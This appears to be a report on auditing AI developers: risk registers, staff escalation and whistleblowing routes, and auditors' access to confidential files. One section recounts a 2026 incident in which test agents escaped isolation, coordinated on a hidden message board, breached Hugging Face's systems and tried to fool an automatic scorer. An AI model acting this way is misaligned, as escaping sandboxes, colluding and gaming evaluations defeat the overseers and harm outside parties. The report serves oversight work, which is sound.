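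The auditor can then compare the register with past incidents. Public incident databases help, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention. The company's own near misses are more useful. Suppose Larkfield's logs show that an agent tried to read another customer's files and failed only because of a permission error. The register should have an entry for an agent that tries this and succeeds. An auditor could pick twenty incidents from the logs and count how many are not covered by any entry.

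To find dangers that have never happened, the auditor can hold a workshop with people who have not read the register. The workshop can borrow the hazard and operability study from chemical engineers, who take each thing a plant should do and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For Larkfield's account-review team, "no" might suggest a holiday when nobody is on duty, and "more" might suggest a flood of alerts that six people can't read. Engineers developed such methods for systems with clear boundaries, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that they work less well for general-purpose models. The workshop should therefore also include testers who explore the model without a list. Campos and colleagues mention a discovery of this kind: once models could read very long documents, they could help with dangerous biology by using material a user supplied, even if they had not learned it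 in training. A company that had relied on removing such material from its training data would have listed the risk but missed this cause.

Interviews take less effort. The auditor can ask people what worries them most before showing them the register, then check whether it includes their answers. Account reviewers, contractors and the engineers who answer alerts at night are good people to ask, since the people who wrote the register may never have consulted them. If three of them independently name the same missing danger, its omission is a finding even if the danger later turns out to be small.

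Finally, a risk that is still in the register can be overlooked if someone has closed its entry, merged it with another or lowered its rating. The auditor should compare old and new versions of the register, list every such change, and ask what new evidence supported it. Suppose the owner of Larkfield's biology entry lowered it from high to medium on 13 May, the day before the release decision, and gave the filter as the reason. If engineers had not changed or retested the filter since April, the approaching launch is a more likely explanation. Even a new filter might not justify the lower rating, because there is still little evidence about how well many AI safeguards work in practice.

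### Estimating how many risks are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. An auditor could use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of risks.

Two teams list Larkfield's catastrophic risks without talking to each other. Team A lists 20, Team B lists 15, and 10 risks are on both lists. Team A therefore found 10 of Team B's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the risks that exist, then its 20 are two-thirds of the total:

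20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams know of 25 different risks between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are missing.

This estimate depends heavily on how the auditor matches risks, such as whether "an agent copies secret files" and "an agent leaks customer data" count as the same risk. If two of the ten matches were really different risks, only eight would match. The estimated total would rise to 37.5 and the known risks to 27, so the number missing would double to about ten.

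Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. But people who work on AI safety read the same papers and often know each other. Suppose 60 risks exist, and 30 of them would never occur to anyone with that background. Both teams would be searching only the other 30, and could easily produce the same lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common. The estimate would still be 30 risks in total, with five missing from both lists, when 35 were actually missing.

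The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, for example a fraud investigator and a hospital biologist as well as AI researchers. But if one team knows only biology and the other only computer security, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate may be far too high. The method also counts every risk equally, although one missing catastrophe matters more than several missing minor risks. A high estimate of missing risks is a good reason to keep looking, but auditors shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

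### The July 2026 break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these methods because much is now known about what OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but according to OpenAI, they got out on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

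Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

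There were warning signs before the alert in late June and the server crash in early July. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed tried and failed to break through to the internet. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. After the crash, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. Before testing resumed, they fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance.

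A comparison with outside lists would probably have found little wrong. OpenAI's framework already covered cyberattacks and several dangers from autonomous models, and Stelling and colleagues had given it the highest score of the twelve for identifying risks. The more specific scenario, in which a company's own safety test harms an outsider, could still have been missing from its risk register. OpenAI has not published an internal risk register, so the public can't tell. The company acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, which suggests such a scenario might have had no clear owner.

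Comparing the register with near misses would have been more promising. From late May, an auditor with the right records could have asked which entry covered an agent that reached the internet from a closed test. The July escape came about six weeks later, so an annual audit would have helped only if it happened to fall in that period. The internal team would also have needed to record what it saw somewhere the auditor would look.

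A workshop might have found part of the problem. Someone could have asked what else the agents might do with the shared internal server they used to download approved software. A security engineer could plausibly have answered that they might use it to get out, because OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to prevent unauthorised connections. Far fewer people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, with some risking failure at their own tasks to help the others. The attack surprised even one of the outside investigators (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a workshop in June with staff from all three companies might have missed the risk,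 because the participants might have reassured one another that it was low.

The investigations also disagree somewhat about the cause, which matters for choosing safeguards. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions would do little to prevent that. Both accounts identify impossible or nearly impossible tasks as a cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If a risk register entry had listed impossible tasks as a cause, its owner could have addressed them before the test began.

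The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation. Most of what the public knows about the warning signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

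OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but in May they were a few odd events among an enormous number of training and test runs. An audit in June could reasonably have reported that agents were escaping from closed tests and that the risk register had no adequate entry for the harm they might do outside. The audit probably wouldn't have predicted an attack by 700 agents, but it wouldn't have needed to if its finding had reached someone who could stop the tests before 8 July.

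## Auditing how staff safety concerns reach decision-makers

At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents before testing resumed in July. Somebody needed to report an odd observation to a person who could stop the tests, and a hotline wouldn't necessarily have made that happen. An auditor of escalation paths tries to find out how reliably such observations reach people with that authority.

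It is harder for employees to get a safety concern to decision-makers when their manager disagrees with it. Developers have set up other channels for these cases, and the law now requires some of them.

### The routes at the main developers

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (12 January 2026) encourages staff to raise safety concerns in their ordinary work first, for example in launch discussions, because resolving them can take a lot of context. Staff who are uncomfortable with this, or think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the campaign group AIWI, points out that the policy gives staff no way to appeal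 or to approach the committee directly.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone raises an AI safety concern, the company conducts a review that has no deadline and that it says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision those people have already made properly.

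This is defensible, since a compliance officer shouldn't overrule a safety team whenever someone disagrees with it. But it makes the initial classification of a report important. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern and intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. When a report first arrives, it may not be clear whether a breach was intentional. An auditor should check how Compliance classified such reports and whether it ever reclassified one.

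Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anonymous reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also runs the policy, so an auditor should check who receives a report about the officer. As AIWI notes, the published policy on the anonymous channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous, even though it broke no rule, would have to raise the concern outside the anonymous channel.

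xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. They may still have good ones. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that it did not make public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. But people deciding whether to work at these companies can't compare the policies, and outsiders can't check whether staff had a route that the company ignored. Campaigning for publication isn't always welcome either. AIWI told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

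The last route is reporting to a regulator. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to outside authorities without notifying the company, and gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. Its value depends on who reads the report. If an employee writes that a model has evaded its developer's control, the Attorney General's office has to work out what that means and whether it is true. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

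### Testing the route at Larkfield

Larkfield's tester objected to the biology test on 12 May, six days before the launch. The auditor would begin by asking randomly chosen staff, before mentioning any hotline, what they would do if they had raised her objection and the advisory group had ignored it. The sample should include contractors and the engineers on night duty. People who can name only their own manager effectively have no other way to raise a concern, and they may not want to ask about one. An AI company insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, a public appeal for companies to publish their policies, found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

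The auditor then sends a test report through Larkfield's anonymous channel, perhaps claiming that the testers used the wrong version of the model. One director authorises this in writing, without telling the compliance team. The authorisation matters because a company may treat a knowingly false report as bad faith, as OpenAI does, and withdraw its protection from the sender. The auditor records how long a reply takes, whether the questions are sensible, who else hears about the report and whether anyone tries to identify the sender. The auditor must disclose the test before Larkfield delays a launch because of it.

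An auditor can learn more from real case files than from a single test. Most developers probably have few enough serious cases for the auditor to read them all, noting when each report arrived, when somebody gave a proper answer, who closed the case and why. The auditor should compare the response time with the release schedule as well as the company's own deadline. If Larkfield allowed itself 30 days, it could answer the tester on 11 June and still meet its deadline, more than three weeks after the model went on sale. It needs a faster procedure for concerns about a pending launch.

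The auditor should look closely at cases that the company closed as business decisions. If Compliance closed the tester's case this way, the auditor would read the papers the executive received and check whether they explained why the tester thought the test understated the danger. The auditor can check OpenAI's standard, that the right people should decide with enough information, fairly easily this way. But the company's lawyers may withhold some files. AIWI found no assurance in OpenAI's policy that the company wouldn't claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. The auditor should at least state how many files the company withheld.

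Next, the auditor traces one concern to the board and compares the employee's words with the summary the directors read. If the employee reported anonymously through a channel that allows replies, the auditor can use it to ask whether the summary was fair.

Retaliation is hard to detect because it can be subtle. OpenAI's definition includes reducing people's responsibilities and isolating them, as well as demotion and dismissal. The auditor can track employees who gave their names when they raised concerns, comparing their pay, promotions, project assignments and departures over the next two years with those of colleagues in similar jobs. Four or five cases are too few for statistics, so the auditor has to read each one and interview those who left. The auditor can't track anonymous reporters this way without first identifying them.

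### Why an empty log is ambiguous

NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems and supplies Anthropic's anonymous channel, describes some leadership teams as having a "goal" of zero reports. NAVEX points out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the system or by making them uncomfortable using it.

Suppose five Larkfield employees each have a serious concern that their managers haven't resolved. If each has an 80% chance of reporting it, the probability of an empty log is 0.2 to the power 5, or about 1 in 3,000. If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, the probability rises to 0.9 to the power 5, or 59%. If nobody has a concern, the log will be empty. An empty log is therefore good evidence against a workforce that is worried and willing to speak, but an auditor can't tell from it whether staff are content or frightened. These figures hold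 only if people decide independently. In practice fear spreads, which makes an empty log even more likely.

An anonymous survey can help distinguish these cases. It should ask whether people had a serious safety concern in the past year that ordinary discussion didn't resolve, whether they reported it and, if not, why. If 24 out of 200 people had such a concern and none used the channel, the empty log is a bad sign. If six say they used it, some reports have probably gone missing. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for very small teams, whose members would be easy to identify, but the most frightened employees may still not answer.

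There is little survey evidence about AI developers so far. *Call on AI Companies* cites interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be unusually dissatisfied. AIWI has developed a survey of frontier developers' employees with Coventry University and plans to publish a report, which will not rank companies.

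### Evidence from other companies

The best evidence on internal reporting comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed nearly two million reports that employees and others had submitted to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, and compared how actively companies used their reporting systems with the lawsuits and government fines they later faced. The data came from NAVEX and, according to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, covered 2004 to 2017.

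Companies with more reports generally had less legal trouble. An increase in reports of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ from the average, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower settlements. According to a summary of the study by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies with more reports also had fewer and smaller government fines.

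This doesn't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits. The companies with more active systems were typically more profitable and older. Good managers might also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The companies were all customers of one vendor, which has an interest in the result. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because they usually follow harm that someone has already noticed.

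Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. It also suggests that requiring a channel isn't enough. American law already required public companies to have an internal whistleblowing system, but Stubben and Welch found that companies used theirs in very different ways, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

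### The legal minimum

California's SB 53 and the engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have very similar whistleblower clauses. The requirements for an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports apply only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | How an auditor would test it |
|---|---|
| Tell covered employees their rights, through a permanent workplace notice or a written one each year that they acknowledge | Compare acknowledgements with the staff list; check new and remote employees |
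| Provide an anonymous internal channel | Send a test report; have a security specialist check whether system logs reveal the sender |
| Update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response | Count the days between messages and read whether they contain any news |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter | Match each logged report with the board papers |
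| Allow an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses | Check who received and opened the file |
| Do not retaliate, or use contracts to prevent protected reports | Read employment and exit agreements; review what happened to people who reported |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the quarterly duty as a duty to share summaries, but the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, refers to "the disclosures and responses" themselves. Showing Larkfield's directors a slide that says there were three reports and all are closed would probably not be enough. An auditor should ask the company which reading it follows and why.

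AIWI found that OpenAI's January policy does not explicitly promise monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, annual notice of employees' rights under California's law, or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway. An auditor could check the case files and board papers, but an employee deciding whether to report something can consult only the policy.

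The laws also exclude many people. Illinois defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's biologist would probably qualify, but an account manager who learned that the biology filter was off for a bank might not. The state's general Whistleblower Act still applies to her, and a company can open its own channel to everyone, as OpenAI does.

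It can also be unclear whether a company counts as a large frontier developer. To qualify under Illinois law, a company must have a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer under California's law. Outsiders may not know how much computing power a company has used, so an auditor may need to check this before testing whether the company meets its duties.

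Another gap is that Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that people need to be able to warn about such activity too, because it could still be catastrophic.

An auditor may never examine how staff safety concerns reach decision-makers unless the company asks. The annual audit in the Illinois bill covers a different section of the bill, so a developer could pass it without the auditor reading the hotline log.

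### Exit agreements and the departures of 2026

An auditor has to read exit agreements as well as the hotline policy, because testing only the hotline could miss restrictions like those reported at OpenAI. OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported that in July, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements could penalise staff who raised concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards. According to Longterm Wiki, departing employees also risked losing vested shares potentially worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. That October, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

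Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that companies under pressure to race would cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

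That startling reply gives an auditor little to investigate. Coxon didn't allege that Anthropic had broken a rule or suppressed a report, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. He mainly objected to the race between companies, which no manager at Anthropic could have resolved alone.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is more useful to an auditor. He worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in an October essay in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and called for safeguards like those of nuclear power plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic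 failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

An auditor could ask Robinson what concerns he raised before he resigned, whom he told, and what they said. The auditor could also compare the drafts of the 12 reports with the published versions and ask who removed any warnings. If the auditor finds no record of his concerns, he may have expressed them only in conversation or thought that reporting them was pointless.

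Even a good escalation path might not have resolved his complaint. OpenAI's Compliance team could reasonably treat "we release models too quickly" as a business decision that the right people had already made. A case file is also a poor way to handle a concern about culture, which may rest on many small incidents. The auditor can help by showing directors the pattern across survey answers, exit interviews and closed cases, including those that Compliance was right to close.

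### When auditors expose the people who talk to them

Audit interviews give employees another chance to raise concerns, but they might also expose them to retaliation if the company finds out who spoke. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that employees can suffer retaliation without ever going to a regulator or a newspaper. It doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people report internally first. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards had done so.

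OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying they feared the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

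Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers shared. A developer has good reasons to protect secrets, and raising safety concerns doesn't entitle anyone to leak them. An auditor would look for written instructions, dated before the conversations, on what staff could tell METR. The auditor would also check whether OpenAI had dismissed staff who mishandled similar information but had raised no safety concerns. If it had only warned them, its explanation would be much less convincing.

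Written protections for staff don't clearly cover speaking to outside auditors. OpenAI prohibits retaliation for taking part in an investigation but doesn't specify whether an outside evaluator's investigation counts. It also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The Illinois bill protects reports to government authorities, to people with authority over the employee, and to covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't mention private auditors.

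The audit contract should specify what staff may share with the auditor and through which channel, and forbid the company from punishing them for doing so. If the company suspects that an employee shared more than the contract allows, an independent director should review the evidence before the company dismisses them. These terms wouldn't stop an employer determined to retaliate, but they would prevent disputes about whether an employee had permission to answer the auditor's questions.

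The auditor can also avoid drawing attention to individuals by interviewing the whole testing team. If the auditor reads the tester's file on Monday and interviews only her on Tuesday, her manager can guess why. The auditor should keep names off Larkfield's systems and ask for consent before sharing anything that could identify someone. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy includes such a consent rule only in its appendix for the European Union.

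Staff may need independent advice before they decide whether to talk to an auditor. AIWI recommends consulting a lawyer before escalating a serious concern, and its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. After the interviews, the auditor should contact interviewees again to check for retaliation. OpenAI says it may check on people 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases, including those about retaliation, but a bad appraisal or missed promotion could come much later. A second check after a year would catch more of these.

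Some of these precautions make the audit less informative. If only one person saw the biology test go wrong, even an anonymous account of it will identify her. The auditor should first look for the same fact in the test logs. If it isn't there, the witness should decide whether her account goes into the report.

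## What auditors are allowed to see

To judge Larkfield's release decision, an auditor needs the advisory group's papers, the tester's objection, the draft results and the messages people sent while deciding. These are also some of Larkfield's most sensitive documents. They may describe an unreleased model, list security weaknesses, name the staff who disagreed and quote a lawyer's advice.

Developers usually have much better reasons to withhold a file from the public than from an auditor. An auditor can read confidential material and report that the company broke its own release rule without disclosing that material. Legally privileged documents are the main exception, because a company can lose the privilege by letting even one outsider read them.

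### Weights, secrets and staff privacy

Model weights need the strongest protection, but a governance auditor rarely needs access to them. A fingerprint of the weights is enough to check that the tested model is the one on sale, and engineers can run any further tests while the auditor watches.

Security details are harder to share because a list of unpatched weaknesses in Larkfield's servers would help a thief, but the auditor needs to know how long Larkfield left them open. The dates, ratings and owners will often be enough, and the auditor can inspect a few full entries on a company screen. Companies can easily overuse security as a reason to withhold information, because many embarrassing facts about safety are also facts about security. If engineers switched off the biology filter for a bank, publishing that would give attackers some information, but it would also show the public that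 Larkfield broke its promise.

American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Larkfield's training methods and launch plans would probably qualify, and the company has reason to worry if the same few audit firms also work for its rivals. But a company doesn't normally lose a trade secret by showing it to someone who has promised confidentiality, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an auditor.

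Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit what auditors publish than what they see, though companies can abuse limits on publication too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. Lawyers may be good at spotting trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's image. Readers can't tell which concern, if either, changed the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing the arrangement at the top of the post.

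Staff privacy covers pay, health, disciplinary files and private remarks in work chats, as well as the names of anonymous reporters. Employees would be right to object to a stranger reading two years of their messages. But Larkfield could cite privacy to keep the auditor out of every chat, including the one where people argued about the launch. The auditor could solve most of this by asking only for messages from 4 to 18 May in the three channels where staff discussed the release, with codes in place of names.

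### Legal privilege

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Its purpose is to encourage people to tell their lawyers the truth. If Larkfield's executive asks a lawyer whether the release could break California law, she should be able to describe the worst test results without fearing that someone suing the company will read her email. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

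Privilege covers a communication but not the facts in it. Emailing the biology score to a lawyer doesn't make the score privileged, and the auditor can still get it from the test server. Copying a lawyer into an engineers' discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged either. When a document mixes legal advice with ordinary business, American courts commonly ask whether legal advice was its primary purpose.

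Auditors can still lose access to a safety review when it is run through lawyers. Suppose one of Larkfield's agents reads another customer's files, and the general counsel, expecting a lawsuit, hires investigators to find out why. Privilege or work-product protection may cover their interview notes, their analysis of the cause and their list of managers who ignored warnings. If nobody else investigates, the auditor gets the raw logs without any analysis of what went wrong. The company may not intend this, but one that wanted to hide bad news could send every safety review through its legal department. An auditor normally can't ask a judge to check the claim of privilege, as an opponent in court could.

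Courts sometimes reject such claims. After its 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to report on the cause. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have wanted a very similar report even without a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant.

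Sharing privileged advice is risky because a company that voluntarily shows it to an outsider usually waives the privilege, and most American courts don't let a company waive it for one reader only. If Larkfield shows its lawyer's memo to the auditor in June, customers who sue in September may be able to demand it, and possibly other advice on the same subject. A confidentiality agreement with the auditor generally won't prevent this. Work-product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually loses it only by showing the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical had not waived work-product protection by showing documents to its auditor, Deloitte. Lawyers who tell a developer to withhold their advice may therefore be right, particularly at OpenAI, which California is suing over the Hugging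 Face break-in.

The best remedy is to keep the facts and the legal advice in separate files. Safety staff find out what happened and write it up for the advisory group, as they would if no lawsuit were likely, and the auditor reads that account. The lawyers advise on liability in a separate memo, which the auditor rarely needs. The audit contract can require a privilege log, like those used in lawsuits, that lists each withheld document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the reason for claiming privilege. If the log has 140 entries for the week before launch and four for a normal week, the auditor should ask why so much of the discussion went through lawyers.

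### How bank examiners read privileged files

Bank supervision shows that confidential access can work on a large scale. Federal examiners work inside the largest American banks, where they read loan files and board papers and question staff. By statute, a bank that gives privileged material to its federal supervisor keeps the privilege against everyone else. The examiners' findings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them without permission.

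The drawback is that the public may learn about a problem only after it has done damage. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a Federal Reserve review published the following month. Supervisors had enough access to find many of the bank's weaknesses but didn't get them fixed in time, and depositors didn't know about the findings.

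The statute covers disclosure to supervisors but not to private auditors, so Larkfield would need a similar law before it could show its auditor privileged files with the same confidence. The Silicon Valley Bank case is a good reason to pair any such law with a duty to publish at least the main conclusions.

### Reading rooms and redactions

Larkfield could put its most sensitive files in a reading room, on computers with no internet connection, and forbid the auditor from copying or removing them. This protects secrets well but leaves the auditor with little evidence if Larkfield later disputes a finding. Larkfield could partly solve this by keeping a sealed copy of every file the auditor relied on, while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. A ban on taking notes is harder to justify, since an auditor can't reliably compare twelve accounts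 of a meeting from memory. Larkfield could allow notes and inspect them, but it would then learn what the auditor suspects.

Companies also want to vet the people who audit them. Background checks are reasonable, but a company could use them to keep out its toughest critic. The company should have to give a reason for each rejection, and the auditor should report how many people the company rejected.

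Auditors can get access in stages. They might read summaries first and ask for the underlying files only where something looks wrong, which exposes fewer secrets. Publication can also be staged. In its pilot with four developers, METR wrote the public report only after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. The weakness in both cases is that the company may control whether the next stage happens.

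An intermediary, such as a retired judge with a security adviser, could compare the full audit report with Larkfield's proposed version and reject any redaction that didn't fit an agreed ground. The intermediary should also confirm that the remaining text gives a fair impression. Larkfield could harmlessly remove the name of an unreleased model, for example, but removing the sentence that says the auditor never saw the model's test results would mislead readers.

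Auditors also need to keep some information from developers. If Larkfield's engineers can read the auditor's test questions in advance, they can prepare the model for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' private information and explores cryptographic and hardware methods for this. Such methods could help an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test. They are less useful for investigating management decisions, such as why an executive ignored a warning.

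Whatever the arrangement, the report should state what the company withheld and which conclusions that affects. For example, it could state that Larkfield withheld the advisory group's messages from 12 to 14 May, citing privilege, and that the auditor therefore couldn't establish whether members had discussed the tester's objection. "Larkfield withheld some confidential material" would be too vague.

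### Access under the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER bill

Legislators have started to write such arrangements into law. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text provides for an annual compliance audit from 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, has a similar audit in its July text and adds an ongoing adequacy assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed organisation. The access terms differ:

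| | Illinois compliance audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can see | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The same, plus records, personnel and systems, with timely access | Unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, with timely access on request |
| Limits the company may impose | Security protocols, including restrictions on notes and copying, on-site review and confidentiality | The same | Reasonable protocols, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
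| What the report must disclose about access | The nature of the information reviewed | The nature of the information reviewed | Any material limit on scope, access or information |

The biggest difference is in access to personnel. Illinois's access clause doesn't mention them, so Larkfield could argue that it owes the auditor files but no interviews. An auditor might reply that the same text requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which is impossible without interviews. The federal bill avoids this dispute by naming personnel explicitly.

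The adequacy assessment also has the best rule on access limits, because the company has to tailor them and the assessor has to report them. Under the two compliance audits, Larkfield could ban note-taking for the whole visit, and the auditor might not have to report it. None of the three access clauses mentions legal privilege, and a court would probably not read a general right to "materials" as overriding it.

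Both texts let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the hidden text for five years. The federal bill also allows redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which is worryingly broad for a safety audit. Larkfield's filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, so Larkfield might try to redact the finding that the filter was switched off.

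Officials may not see the full audit report either. In Illinois, the state agency and the Attorney General can ask for the report but get a redacted copy. The federal bill is inconsistent on this point. One clause gives the responsible Commerce Department official the redacted report, while another gives that official an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts before publication.

### Amodei's proposal to embed evaluators

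On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators would get desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures. They could publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including findings on "the access they received or didn't receive". Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours.

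Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company which reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because no developer could let an evaluator publish its unfixed security holes, and one that had to allow it would show the evaluator much less.

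Lilian Edwards' objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and this is a real danger while Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment of how far AI had sped up the company's research may all have been justified, but the public cannot check. An outside intermediary would answer much of her objection.

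Chiodo also worries that evaluators who go to staff drinks every Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Yet he says that auditors need access "to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. Both points can be true, but there is a tension between them because auditors may grow to like the people they need to explain the documents. Companies could rotate the evaluators, and colleagues who have never worked in the building could review their drafts.

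### OpenAI's embedded assessors

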